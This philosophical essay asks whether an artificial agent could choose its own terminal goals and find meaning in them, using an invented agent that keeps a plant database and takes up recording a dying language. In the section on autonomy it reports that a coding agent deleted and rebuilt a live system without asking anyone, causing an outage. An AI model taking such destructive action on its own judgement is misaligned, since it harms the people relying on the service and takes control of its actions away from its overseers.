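# Can an Artificial System Create Its Own Meaning of Life? Terminal Goals and Self-Chosen Commitments

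## What does it mean to create a meaning of life?

An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. People ordinarily supply that goal. For example, a route planner looks for short routes because its programmers wanted them. Philosophers and AI researchers both ask whether an artificial agent could settle its own ultimate aims, and so in some sense create a meaning of life for itself. Philosophers have long argued over whether people discover their ultimate aims, as realists about value hold, or make them, as constructivists hold. AI researchers came to the topic out of a practical concern that an agent with new aims might stop doing what its makers built it to do, and might do something harmful instead.

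### Meaning of life and meaning in a life

People who ask about the meaning of life may want to know whether the human species, or even the universe, has a point. Or they may want to know what would make one existence, usually their own, worthwhile or significant. Philosophers call this meaning *in* life, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), a large majority of contemporary analytic philosophers have been interested in it rather than in the point of humanity as such. If an artificial system created a meaning of life, it would also be of this kind, because a machine that takes up a project does not give the human species a purpose by doing so.

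Most of these philosophers treat meaning in life as something good for its own sake that comes in degrees, so one life, or part of a life, can have more of it than another. They also distinguish it from happiness and moral goodness. Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that feeds its user pleasant experiences, could provide a happy life, but very few philosophers would call that life meaningful. Becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a person's life, though it has little to do with virtue. If these philosophers are right, neither signs of contentment in an artificial system nor a long record of good behaviour would settle whether its existence had meaning.

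### Goals, utility functions and commitments

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because achieving it serves another goal. Aristotle drew this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he observed that people choose wealth and flutes for the sake of something else, so not every end is a final end (the philosophers' term for a terminal goal).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket and pockets the car keys, but takes them out again after hearing on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. Having the keys was an instrumental goal, and the person dropped it once it no longer helped them get chocolate. By contrast, a person who likes eating chocolate does not derive that preference from what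 eating it will lead to later.

This suggests a rough test, which is to take away the further result and see whether the pursuit stops. Yudkowsky himself points out a flaw in it. A man who wants to save his sister's life for its own sake would not do it if saving her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish therefore seems to depend on consequences, but nobody would conclude that he valued his sister only as a means to something else.

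He gets round the difficulty by leaving English behind and setting out a simple decision procedure. Its central part is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes. Suppose the sister has pneumonia. There are two outcomes: she lives, with a utility of 1, or she dies, with a utility of 0. There are two actions, giving her penicillin or not giving it. The agent believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

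- penicillin: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9
- no penicillin: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

The agent picks the action with the higher figure and gives the drug. Penicillin is not in the utility function and matters only through the probabilities. If the agent came to believe that penicillin made pneumonia worse, it would withhold the drug without any change in what it ultimately wanted. Formally, then, terminal goals belong to the utility function, while instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what leads to what. This also resolves the black hole puzzle, because "sister lives, Earth destroyed" is a separate outcome with its own very low number.

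A utility function does not determine what an agent should want. The reference article *utility function* notes that nothing in the theory requires chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* likewise describes the approach as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. An agent's choices can also be consistent with a utility function it has never represented internally, just as a shopper can have steady preferences among ice creams without writing down a score for each. An engineer who looks for a system's terminal goals may therefore find no list of numbers.

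A commitment is a decision to stick to an aim or plan, which the agent does not reconsider each time its inclinations change. For example, a woman decides in January to swim every morning before work. One morning in February she would much rather stay in bed, but she goes swimming because she has already settled the matter. She can hold this commitment whether she swims for her health or because she loves it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial agent may miss out on good deals if its partners doubt that it will keep its side. The agent could then have an interest in making it a terminal goal to honour its earlier commitments, and in letting others verify that it has this goal.

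### The plant-database agent

In an invented case, a botanical institute builds an AI research agent to maintain a plant database. The agent merges duplicate entries, corrects Latin names and adds new finds from published papers. One winter the work runs short, and the institute tells the agent that it may use its spare hours as it likes. The agent has come across plant names in old field notes from a language with eleven elderly speakers left, and it begins to record that language. It writes to the speakers' families, arranges recordings, and drafts a dictionary and then a grammar. Plant names fill only a few pages, and the rest covers kinship, weather, verbs and jokes. When the database work picks up in spring, the agent does it but keeps spending its spare hours on the language, even in weeks when nobody answers its letters and another project would show quicker results.

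The agent's persistence looks like commitment, but it is harder to tell from the outside whether its goal is instrumental or terminal. Perhaps it expects the old names to improve the database, in which case recording the language is a means to an end, like pocketing the car keys. The kinship terms and the jokes count against that reading, but the agent might still be recording the language for some other end, such as the approval of the institute's staff or practice with unfamiliar languages. The goal is terminal only if the agent values recording the language apart from anything it expects the record to bring about.

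### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who concludes from this story that the agent has created its own meaning of life could be making any of three claims, each of which needs separate evidence.

1. The agent sets its own ends. It has at least one terminal goal that it took up by itself.
2. Those ends give it reasons. Something now counts in favour of its carrying on with the dictionary, beyond the bare fact that it is disposed to carry on.
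3. Its existence is meaningful because of those ends.

An agent can set itself an end and have no reason to pursue it. For example, a man might wrongly believe that his neighbour has slandered him, make the neighbour's ruin his aim in life, and keep that aim long after he could hope to gain anything from it. He has set himself an end, but since the slander never happened, it is hard to see what reason he has to pursue it. Realists can agree with this, and so can many constructivists, provided that the man would drop the aim if he knew the facts.

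Having reasons does not guarantee meaning either. Susan Wolf gives the example of a person who collects a big ball of string, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard examples. When the collector passes a length of string on the pavement, he arguably has a reason to pick it up that other passers-by lack, though it is a small one, far from a reason to get out of bed in the morning. Many philosophers deny that the ball of string could make his life meaningful, however much he cares about it. They use this example to argue against subjectivism, the view that meaning depends on a person's own attitudes. On this view, roughly, something is meaningful for a person if she sets out to get it and gets it.

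Some subjectivists accept that the string collector's life is meaningful. If they are right, an agent that sets itself an end and attains it has met most of the requirements for meaning (unless only persons can have meaningful lives, which philosophers also dispute). If their opponents are right, the end must also be worth pursuing. Compiling a dictionary of a dying language is a better candidate than collecting string. But the dictionary's value does not by itself make the agent's existence meaningful, just as printing precious books does not make a printing press's existence meaningful.

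The word "because" in the claim about meaning also excludes meaning that someone else supplies. On the most influential God-centred theory, which is also the oldest in the Western tradition, a person's existence is significant exactly to the extent that she fulfils a purpose God has assigned to her. A defender of machine meaning could say something similar about makers and machines: the agent's existence was already significant while it faithfully looked after the plant database. Even if that were true, the agent would not have *created* the meaning, because the institute would have supplied it along with the job.

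### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers already call many artificial systems autonomous. In AI and robotics, as the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig explains in *Fully autonomous AI*, the word generally means the capacity to operate without human guidance. Robots on an assembly line work reliably because people have carefully prepared everything around them. A self-driving car has to pick the appropriate action in each situation on streets that nobody has prepared, but its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, stays fixed. In philosophy, the word generally means a stronger capacity, which Totschnig takes from Immanuel Kant, to "give oneself the law", or to decide by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. His example is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to attaining knowledge or realizing justice.

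An agent can be highly autonomous in the engineer's sense without choosing its own end. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an incident from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in one of the company's cloud services. Kiro concluded that the most efficient fix was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and it did so without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage. It chose this drastic means entirely without supervision, but the end, fixing the defect, was still the one it had been given.

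Kant's own standard is stricter than Totschnig's examples suggest. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), a will is autonomous when it is "a law to itself", independently of any object it happens to want, which means acting only on rules that it could also will as universal law. When the rule comes from a wanted object, the will is heteronomous, or subject to a law from elsewhere. A man who refrains from lying to keep his reputation is heteronomous; he would be autonomous if he refrained even when a lie would do him no harm. Nobody told the plant-database agent to record the language, but that alone does not make it autonomous by Kant's standard. If something like fascination drives it, then in Kant's terms its law comes from the object of that fascination, and it is heteronomous.

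Many philosophers now use a looser notion alongside Kant's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, with personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of life by acting on motives that are their own. Totschnig's devotee of knowledge and the agent with its dictionary both fit personal autonomy better. Philosophers also distinguish freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns where those desires come from and whether they are authentically one's own. The institute gave the agent some freedom by giving it spare hours, but that does not settle whether the wish to record the language is the agent's own.

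Medsker and Virmani state that no current AI system has the capacity that Kant described. They are concerned about accountability. In their view, whatever looks like a decision by the system goes back to objectives, constraints and permissions that people chose, and talk of autonomy obscures those people's role. They would presumably ask who trained the plant-database agent and who let it write letters. Totschnig could agree with them about every existing system, because he argues only that full autonomy is possible, not that anyone can build it today. He disagrees with the many writers on AI risk who think an agent cannot rationally change its final goal, since the change would work against that goal. He thinks an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as it develops, and he asks how confident anyone can be that the law it then gives itself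 will include respect for human beings.

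## Are ultimate aims discovered or made?

Suppose a visitor to the botanical institute asks why the plant-database agent should spend its spare hours on a dying language. A realist about value might answer that a record of the language is worth having whatever anyone wants, and that the agent noticed this. The realist must then explain why this particular agent should care about that value. Someone who thinks agents make their own aims might answer that the project is worth the agent's while because the agent took it up. They must then explain why the choice isn't arbitrary, and why counting the gravel in the car park wouldn't have done just as well. Philosophers have mostly discussed these problems in relation to human beings, and their theories tend to handle one better than the other.

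### Aims that an agent finds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably the most influential argument for the view that God assigns people their purpose is that only such a purpose could be the source of moral rules that hold for everyone, or of objective values in general. On this argument, a world without God could contain animal pleasures but not a moral code that binds everyone, and human lives would make no sense without such a code.

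The usual reply goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Does God command kindness because it is good, or is kindness good because God commands it? If God commands it because it is good, it was good before the command, and people could aim at it without believing in God. If the command makes it good, God could have made cruelty good by commanding that instead. The worry about arbitrary aims would then apply to God's choice rather than to human choices.

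Other critics, including Kurt Baier, object that a creator who made people for a purpose would degrade them by expecting them to defer to a superior's aims. Thomas Nagel makes a related point in his essay *The Absurd*. If people discovered that another species was raising them for meat, they would know what they were for, but that would not make their lives meaningful. The best argument for divine purpose does not carry over to the plant-database agent and its makers, because nobody thinks the institute is the source of all value.

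Aristotle looked for a purpose in human nature, without relying on a command. His function argument, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from the idea that the good of a flute-player or a sculptor lies in doing his characteristic work well. It would be strange, he says, if carpenters and tanners had a function and human beings as such had none. He then looks for what is unique to human life. He sets aside nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves activity guided by reason, and he concludes that the human good is to do this well over a complete life.

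This explains fairly well why the agent should care, because the standard comes from what the agent itself is. The argument is weaker in the step from "peculiar to human beings" to "good for human beings". Bernard Williams pointed out that one could use the same method to pick out making fire, or killing things for fun. Even if reasoning well makes someone a good specimen of the species, he may ask why he should want to be one, just as a sculptor can ask whether to go on sculpting. The plant-database agent has a much clearer function than any human being, since the institute wrote it down. By that standard, a good agent of its kind keeps a good database, and the dictionary counts only if one describes the function more broadly, say as adding to botanical and linguistic knowledge.

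Realists about value think ultimate aims can be discovered without appealing to a creator or a function. Derek Parfit, the best-known recent defender of this view, argues that there are objective truths about what people have reason to want and do. One such truth might be that if an action would leave somebody in agony, this counts against doing it, even for a person who does not mind. His best-known example is a man who cares about his own pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will hate it when it comes. Most people think he is making a mistake, but it is hard to say what the mistake is if his reasons depend only on what he wants.

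Parfit also concludes from his realism that nothing matters if there are no objective normative truths, according to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of other philosophers' responses to him. Sharon Street, one of the contributors, denies this. She argues that something can matter *to* someone without mattering in Parfit's sense, and that people who reject objective value can still believe in reasons.

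Realists also have to explain what objective values are and how anyone knows about them. J. L. Mackie thought such values would have to be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Street argues that natural selection shaped what human beings are inclined to value, for example by favouring those who looked after their children. If it did so without regard to objective values, human judgements would match those values only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists may reply that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive objective values, but that is a scientific hypothesis, and it is a worse explanation than the simpler one that certain attitudes helped people to survive and have children. The same difficulty would arise for an artificial agent whose values were shaped by training.

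According to the Australian Book Review's account of the debate, Simon Blackburn objects that ethics must engage people's motives and that Parfit never explains how objective truths do this. A realist can say that the plant-database agent has a reason to record the language if the record is valuable, and that it would have had this reason even if it had spent the winter counting gravel. But the realist has not yet explained what would motivate the agent to stop counting gravel.

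### Aims that an agent makes

Jean-Paul Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, says that a person first exists and only afterwards defines himself by what he does. He contrasts this with a paper-knife, a blunt blade for cutting the pages of a book. Its maker has an idea of the knife and its purpose before making it, so its essence, meaning the formula and the qualities that define it, comes before its existence. People who believe in a creator tend to think of human beings in the same way, with God as a superior craftsman. Sartre says that the atheists of the eighteenth century dropped God but kept the idea of a human nature that every person exemplifies. He thinks a consistent atheist has to drop that idea too.

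Sartre illustrates this with a student who came to him for advice during the war. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his mother lived alone with him, had nobody else to console her, and would be in despair if he left. Under Christian teaching he should love his neighbour, but that could mean either his mother or his fellow fighters. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means did not help either, because he seemed likely to break it whichever way he went. He thought of relying on the strength of his feelings, but Sartre says he could only show that he loved his mother enough to stay by staying. Even asking a priest would have been a kind of decision, since some priests supported the resistance and others collaborated, and he would have known roughly what each would advise.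 Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

The example supports a more general argument, which I think is Sartre's best. Even if there were signs or commands from outside, somebody would have to interpret them. Abraham heard a voice tell him to sacrifice his son, and he had to judge for himself whether it was an angel's. Sartre also knew a Jesuit who had lost his father, failed in love and then failed his military examination. He took all this as a sign that God meant him for the religious life, but he could as easily have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary.

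Critics told Sartre that on this view it does not matter what anyone chooses. He answered that a person in a real situation has to choose, since even refusing is a choice, and is responsible for the result. He compared moral choice to painting, where nobody can say in advance which picture a painter ought to paint, yet a finished Picasso is not called irresponsible for that reason. Critics also charged that values are not serious if people choose them. Sartre said only that he was sorry, but that without God somebody had to invent them.

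Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, found a weakness in Sartre's example of the student. The student is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him, and he did not create either claim by choosing it. If he had, he could resolve the conflict by cancelling one. Sartre's position seems to need something unchosen too, because he says that anyone who honestly recognises that values depend on them can only will freedom, including other people's.

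The plant-database agent is like Sartre's paper-knife in its origin, because the institute knew the agent's purpose before building it. The comparison fits less well with what the agent did that winter, because the institute had not planned the dictionary. Sartre would still not consider the agent equal to a human being unless it had a subjective life, which raises the separate problem of machine consciousness.

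Like Sartre, the American philosopher Richard Taylor thought that meaning comes from within, but he attributed it to desire rather than choice. His chapter *The Meaning of Life*, in *Good and Evil*, begins with the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, only for it to roll back down each time. Taylor says this existence is meaningless because nothing comes of it, and that it would be just as meaningless if the stone were a pebble Sisyphus could carry without effort.

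Taylor then changes the story in two ways. In one version, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful, lasting temple out of them, so his work has a point. In the other, the stones still roll back, but the gods put a substance in his veins that gives him an insatiable desire to roll stones, so he gets exactly what he wants forever. Taylor at first says that the second change adds no meaning, since only Sisyphus's attitude has changed.

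Later in the chapter, Taylor has second thoughts. Once the temple is finished, Sisyphus has nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, and he will be infinitely bored. Human achievements, unlike the temple, do not last forever. Taylor describes a ruined farmhouse and says that the family who lived there had no need to ask what it was all for, because their wills were in what they were doing from day to day. He says much the same about birds that migrate across the globe every year, which would be no better off in a cage with plenty of food. The strange meaning that the contented Sisyphus has may therefore be the kind people were looking for.

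The argument about boredom is not very strong, because Sisyphus could build a second temple and would then have both an activity he cares about and something to show for it. Taylor also seems to have wanted more than desire in the end. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he holds that lives are meaningful only if they are creative, and rolling the same stone forever is not creative. On Taylor's earlier view, though, the plant-database agent's existence has a meaning for it as long as it has a will to go on with the dictionary, even if its engineers implanted that will as the gods implanted Sisyphus's.

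### The contented Sisyphus and the view from outside

Susan Wolf does not envy the contented Sisyphus. She argues that he must see something in stone-rolling to find it fulfilling, but she thinks there is nothing to see. The drug must therefore have either deluded him or dulled his mind so much that he no longer notices how futile the work is. In either case, he may be worse off than the original Sisyphus, who at least understood his situation.

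Wolf's own view combines an inner and an outer condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her slogan, "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." On this view, the contented Sisyphus gets no meaning from his project because it does not deserve his attraction to it, and a charity worker who does a great deal of good gets none from the work if all of it is boring to them. Some philosophers find this too strict about the charity worker, whose life seems to them at least somewhat significant, though pride in the work would make it more so.

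Wolf answers the question about caring well, because on her view an aim the agent doesn't care about adds no meaning to its existence. But she needs objective attractiveness to rule out the stone, and she admits that she has no satisfactory theory of it, so her view inherits some of realism's difficulties. In the dictionary case, her doubt would be whether the plant-database agent can be attracted to anything.

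Nagel doubts that any project, however attractive, is safe from a certain kind of question. But he rejects the common reasons for calling life absurd: that it is short, that human beings are tiny, and that nothing they do will matter in a million years. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same token nothing that happens in a million years matters now. A life that is absurd at seventy years would be no less absurd if it lasted forever. Nor does everything need a further justification, since it is reasonable to take an aspirin for a headache without any grand purpose.

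Nagel argues that life is absurd because of a conflict within each person. People cannot help taking their lives seriously. They plan, worry about their appearance and work for decades at their careers. Yet they can always step back and see that what they take seriously rests on habits and responses they never justified and could not justify without relying on others of the same sort. They then carry on as before. According to *Camus' Dynamite* in The Wilson Quarterly, Albert Camus instead traced absurdity to the shock of discovering that the universe is not intelligible. He recommended defiance, which Nagel finds a little self-pitying. Nagel recommends irony.

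Larger purposes do not help, in his view, because people can step back from God's plan or the progress of science just as they can from a career. If he is right, discovering an objective purpose would not end the questioning. But the capacity to step back is also necessary for absurdity. A mouse's life is not absurd, because the mouse cannot look at itself from outside. The same would be true of the plant-database agent if it only worked through entries and recordings. Its existence would be absurd only if it took the dictionary seriously and could also see that its reasons for doing so ran out.

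### Korsgaard: from reflection to the value of humanity

Constructivists try to derive reasons from this same ability to step back. They accept that there are truths about what an agent ought to do. *Constructivism in metaethics* explains that these truths consist in what agents would agree to under certain conditions, and so depend on the practical standpoint. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, which grew out of her lectures in the 1990s, contains the most ambitious argument of this kind.

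She first describes a lawyer who has read David Hume. A rich client has died and left his money to medical research, but among his papers the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew. The lawyer could easily suppress it. She would disapprove of herself if she did, but Hume has taught her that people disapprove of injustice because it *usually* does harm, and this injustice would do only good. Her disapproval now looks groundless to her, so she is tempted to go by usefulness instead. But she doesn't believe that usefulness is a reason in itself. Her wish to be useful is also an inclination, so she can ask whether it gives her a reason to act.

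Korsgaard thinks that every reflective being is in the lawyer's position. A lower animal acts on its desires, whereas a human being can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether to act on it. She then needs a reason to act, and on Korsgaard's account of reflective endorsement, a desire gives her one only if she can endorse it on reflection.

Endorsement needs a principle, or the agent would be choosing for no reason. But no outside authority can impose the principle on a free will, so the will has to give itself one. Kant thought this led to the categorical imperative, his rule about universal law. Korsgaard agrees, but she says the rule by itself does not settle whose interests the law has to cover. Someone could make it a law to act on whatever desire she has at the moment, or to look after her own interests over her whole life. Morality requires a law that all rational beings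 could agree to live by together, and Kant's argument does not show that a free will must adopt such a law.

Korsgaard uses "practical identity" to mean a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. A person usually has several such identities, such as mother, doctor, Catholic or friend. Each gives her reasons to do certain things and rules out others. For example, someone who values herself as a doctor has a reason to answer a call at night, and she cannot sell a patient's secrets without acting against who she takes herself to be.

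Most such identities are contingent. A doctor can retire, and a Catholic can lose her faith. The last part of the argument is supposed to find one that is not:

1. A reflective being cannot act without reasons.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities.
3. She can give up any particular identity of this sort, but she cannot do without all of them, because then she would have no reason to do anything.
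4. Her need for an identity does not come from being a doctor or a Catholic. It comes from her humanity, by which Korsgaard means her nature as a reflective being that needs reasons.
5. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value her humanity as well.

In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, Korsgaard concludes from this that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true." She later restates the idea slightly differently in *Valuing Our Humanity*, where she argues that when people take what is good for them to be worth pursuing absolutely, they express a value that they necessarily place on themselves. To get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's, she adds that reasons are public. If my pain gives me a reason to want you to stop, it can also give you a reason to stop, much as a word means the same thing to both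 of us.

If the argument works, agents make their aims but are not free to make just any, and the question about caring does not arise, because the values are already implicit in what the agent is doing. But several of its steps are doubtful. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it might just watch the rest of the person believe and act. He also asks why, if it does decide, it must do so by reasons, which are general. Step 5 is open to the objection that a source of value need not itself be valuable, just as a source of heat in a chemical reaction need not be hot beforehand. G. A. Cohen raised the case of a member of the Mafia whose practical identity commits him to killing when his honour requires it. Korsgaard conceded that this identity gives the man a real obligation, though she thought further reflection would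 lead him to give it up.

She does not mention biology in her argument. If the plant-database agent can step back from its impulse to record the language and ask whether to act on it, then "keeper of the language" could become a practical identity for it, and the argument would commit it to valuing its own reflective nature and eventually everybody else's. Otherwise, it is in the same position as the lower animal, and the argument does not apply to it.

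### Street: reasons from what an agent already values

Street is also a constructivist, but she does not believe that reflection by itself leads to morality. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she starts from an agent who already values some things and asks what those values entail from the agent's own point of view.

She first needs an account of what it is to value something, since valuing a thing takes more than wanting it. She argues that part of judging that one has reason to do something is seeing some reason to take the steps one knows it requires. Suppose a man says he has overwhelming reason to be in Vienna tonight, and he knows he can get there only by train. If he sincerely sees no reason at all to board a train, the natural conclusion is that he does not really believe what he said. This rule is part of the attitude itself, so no outside authority had to lay it down.

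This allows Street to say what follows from an agent's values without sharing them. An observer may think that a gifted mathematician wastes her life if she spends it counting blades of grass, but can still see that her values give her a reason to buy a calculator.

The central claim, as summarised in *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), is that an agent has a reason to do something if doing it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other normative judgements. Suppose the plant-database agent judges that it has reason to go on recording the speakers, and also strong reason not to distress their families. It then learns that the recordings badly distress the families. If it cares more about the families than about finishing the dictionary, its judgement in favour of recording fails by its own standards. It was wrong about its reasons, even though no value outside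 its standpoint made it wrong.

So an agent can be mistaken on Street's view, although the theory adds no values of its own. Many of its supporters see this combination as its main attraction. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) raises five objections to the theory's supposed strengths. Other critics object that it gives incoherent agents too little guidance, because their judgements conflict and may leave them without a reason to do anything.

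The most familiar objection concerns coherent agents with cruel or strange aims. Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and who, on reflection, finds nothing in his other values that counts against this aim. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people, and she thinks he has made no mistake about his reasons. She says something similar about a fully coherent version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays.

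Street makes this easier to accept by pointing out that everyone else still has excellent reason, from their own standpoints, to lock Caligula up. She also notes that he is a philosopher's invention, whereas real people share an evolutionary history and grow up among others, so even cruel people nearly always have some values that count against their cruelty. This second reply does not obviously extend to an artificial agent, which need not have evolved or grown up among others. Street's theory is about what reasons such an agent would have. The orthogonality thesis addresses the separate question of whether engineers could build a highly intelligent agent with a repugnant terminal goal.

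### Arbitrary aims and indifferent agents

The question about arbitrariness combines the worry that an aim has an accidental origin with the worry that nothing counts in its favour. A father loves his children because they happen to be his, and he would have loved other children if he had had them instead. His love has an accidental origin, but he does not look after his daughter on a whim, because plenty in his own standpoint counts in favour of doing so. Street can say the same about aims in general. The plant-database agent would probably have taken up something else if the old field notes had not contained those names, but that does not show that it now has no reason to finish the dictionary.

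This reply works only for an agent that already has other values for the aim to fit. It also doesn't answer the case of the coherent Caligula. Anyone who finds that case intolerable will want either Korsgaard's limit on what an agent can endorse or an objective value that Caligula has failed to see. David Wiggins raises a psychological objection to the view that choosing is enough. He says that the will craves objective reasons and often could not go forward unless it thought it had them. Sartre's student would hardly have been so troubled if he had believed that either course would become right the moment he took it.

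"Why should this agent care?" is also ambiguous. It may be a request for a reason, in which case a realist can point to the value and say that a person who ignores agony still has a reason to attend to it. Or it may be a question about what would move the agent. Then the realist has to turn to psychology, or to engineering in the case of a machine, because a value that nothing in the agent responds to will not affect what it does. Even if Parfit is entirely right about reasons, that does not make an artificial agent any more likely to act on them.

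Choosing an end contributes less to an agent's reasons for pursuing it than one might expect. A realist thinks that the dictionary's value provides the reason, while Street thinks that the agent's other values do. Sartre comes closest to saying that the choice alone provides it, and he has the most trouble explaining why his student found the choice hard. It is hardest to explain how choosing could provide a reason in the case of an agent's very first aim. If the plant-database agent had valued nothing when it came across the old field notes, it would have had no judgements to test the new project against, and on Street's view it could not have had a reason to take the project up.

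## Can an agent choose a terminal goal for a reason?

A woman decides to make surgery one of her terminal goals, and a friend asks her why. If she answers that people respect surgeons, then she seems to want respect, and surgery is only a way of getting it. If she has no answer, her choice looks like a whim. So it seems she can choose surgery for a reason or choose it as a terminal goal, but not both.

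Many philosophers have concluded that nobody reasons about terminal goals at all. Aristotle says that "we deliberate not about ends but about means," and that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume thought every such chain must end in something people want for its own sake, and that reason cannot supply it. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, states the modern version of this view, that only the choice of means can be more or less rational, not the ends themselves.

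Saying that the decision itself creates the reason doesn't help much. If a man has no reason to walk to Edinburgh, deciding to walk there shouldn't by itself give him a reason to buy boots. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) calls this illegitimate bootstrapping, because it would let people create reasons for themselves simply by an act of will.

### What terminal goals are good for

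The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1992) argues in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* that terminal goals are themselves useful, because people need them to have anything worth doing. He starts from the ordinary idea that a means gets its value from the end it serves, and ultimately from a terminal goal. A person with no terminal goals would therefore find nothing useful. They could still act, but their activity would have no point and they would be bored.

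On Frankfurt's view, goals can be compared by the activity they require. He imagines a person who could bring about a great benefit just by pressing a button. If pressing it were her only meaningful activity, he says, her life would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that took complex and varied work. He is talking about meaning for her, so he can still agree that she should press the button.

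Frankfurt's argument gives people a reason to have some terminal goal, but it doesn't yet explain how anyone could take up surgery for that reason without turning surgery into a means.

### Choosing an end and pursuing it

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) says that the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. His example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She eventually chooses medicine and becomes a surgeon. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. Choosing surgery was a means to settling on a career, but Kate can now pursue surgery for its own sake.

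If Kate had become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate. Her wish to settle on a career also goes away, but only because she has fulfilled it, and she still has her reasons to operate.

A critic might say that Kate must still be operating in order to have a career. Schmidtz replies that a person can value something without trying to get it. He values his car while it is parked on a hill, but he has to chase it only if the brake fails. Kate likewise values having a career without needing to look for one.

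This reply works less well against a more general form of the objection. Schmidtz thinks that finding a career and finding a spouse are both part of one overarching end, finding things to live for, which people may never finish. Perhaps Kate is devoted to her husband only as a way of having someone to live for. In response, Schmidtz asks what would happen if her husband died in a car accident. If her devotion were only a means, she ought to drop it and look for a replacement. She can't do that, because she now wants him in particular, even though she once wanted only someone or other.

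Schmidtz treats this as a matter of psychology. He accepts that some people go on pursuing their careers just to make money or keep busy, since his argument requires only that the change happen sometimes. A student may even choose philosophy partly because she expects to come to love it. Bostrom's agent, which makes keeping its word a terminal goal so that others will trade with it, would be choosing an end in the same way.

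Kate can also compare possible ends. She plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that medicine does. A good end should also be difficult enough to keep her occupied without overwhelming her. Her satisfaction is an imperfect guide. A chess champion may be completely satisfied with chess because he has lost the capacity to care about anything else. If no option stands out, Schmidtz thinks Kate should pick one and hope to grow into it. The same applies to choosing means. A man who needs a car and can't decide which is best will at some point do better to buy one than to keep looking.

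Schmidtz suggests that people begin with an instinct to survive, which gives them a reason to find things to live for, because having such things strengthens their will to survive. Once they have found them, they also have a reason to survive, because they have to be alive to pursue them. Each end in this circle then has a reason behind it, including survival, the end they began with. Schmidtz compares the instinct to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. He thinks a desire to be happy or to avoid boredom might play the same role.

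The circle doesn't show that a goal is worth pursuing, since a man who lives for counting gravel could complete it too. Counting keeps him going, and he keeps going in order to count. Schmidtz himself says he has shown how terminal goals can be rational as choices, which is different from showing that the ends are rational in themselves. A realist would want to add that surgery is worth pursuing because it saves lives.

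The plant-database agent can choose a goal the way Kate did only if it has something like her teenage wish. Being allowed to use its spare hours as it liked did not give it that wish. An agent that cared only about the database might have spent the winter rechecking the Latin names. Suppose instead that training gave the agent a tendency to look for projects. It considers sorting the institute's old seed catalogues, which would take an afternoon, and then the dictionary, which would take years and make good use of its skill with languages. It chooses the dictionary in order to have a project.

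In March the institute offers the agent another project that would fill its spare hours just as well. If the agent switches at once, it was probably compiling the dictionary to keep busy. If it declines, and the dictionary serves none of its other goals, that is fairly good evidence that the dictionary has become a terminal goal, chosen for a reason. Kate grew into surgery through habit, and the agent would need some substitute for that, such as further training on its own work or a lasting memory of it.

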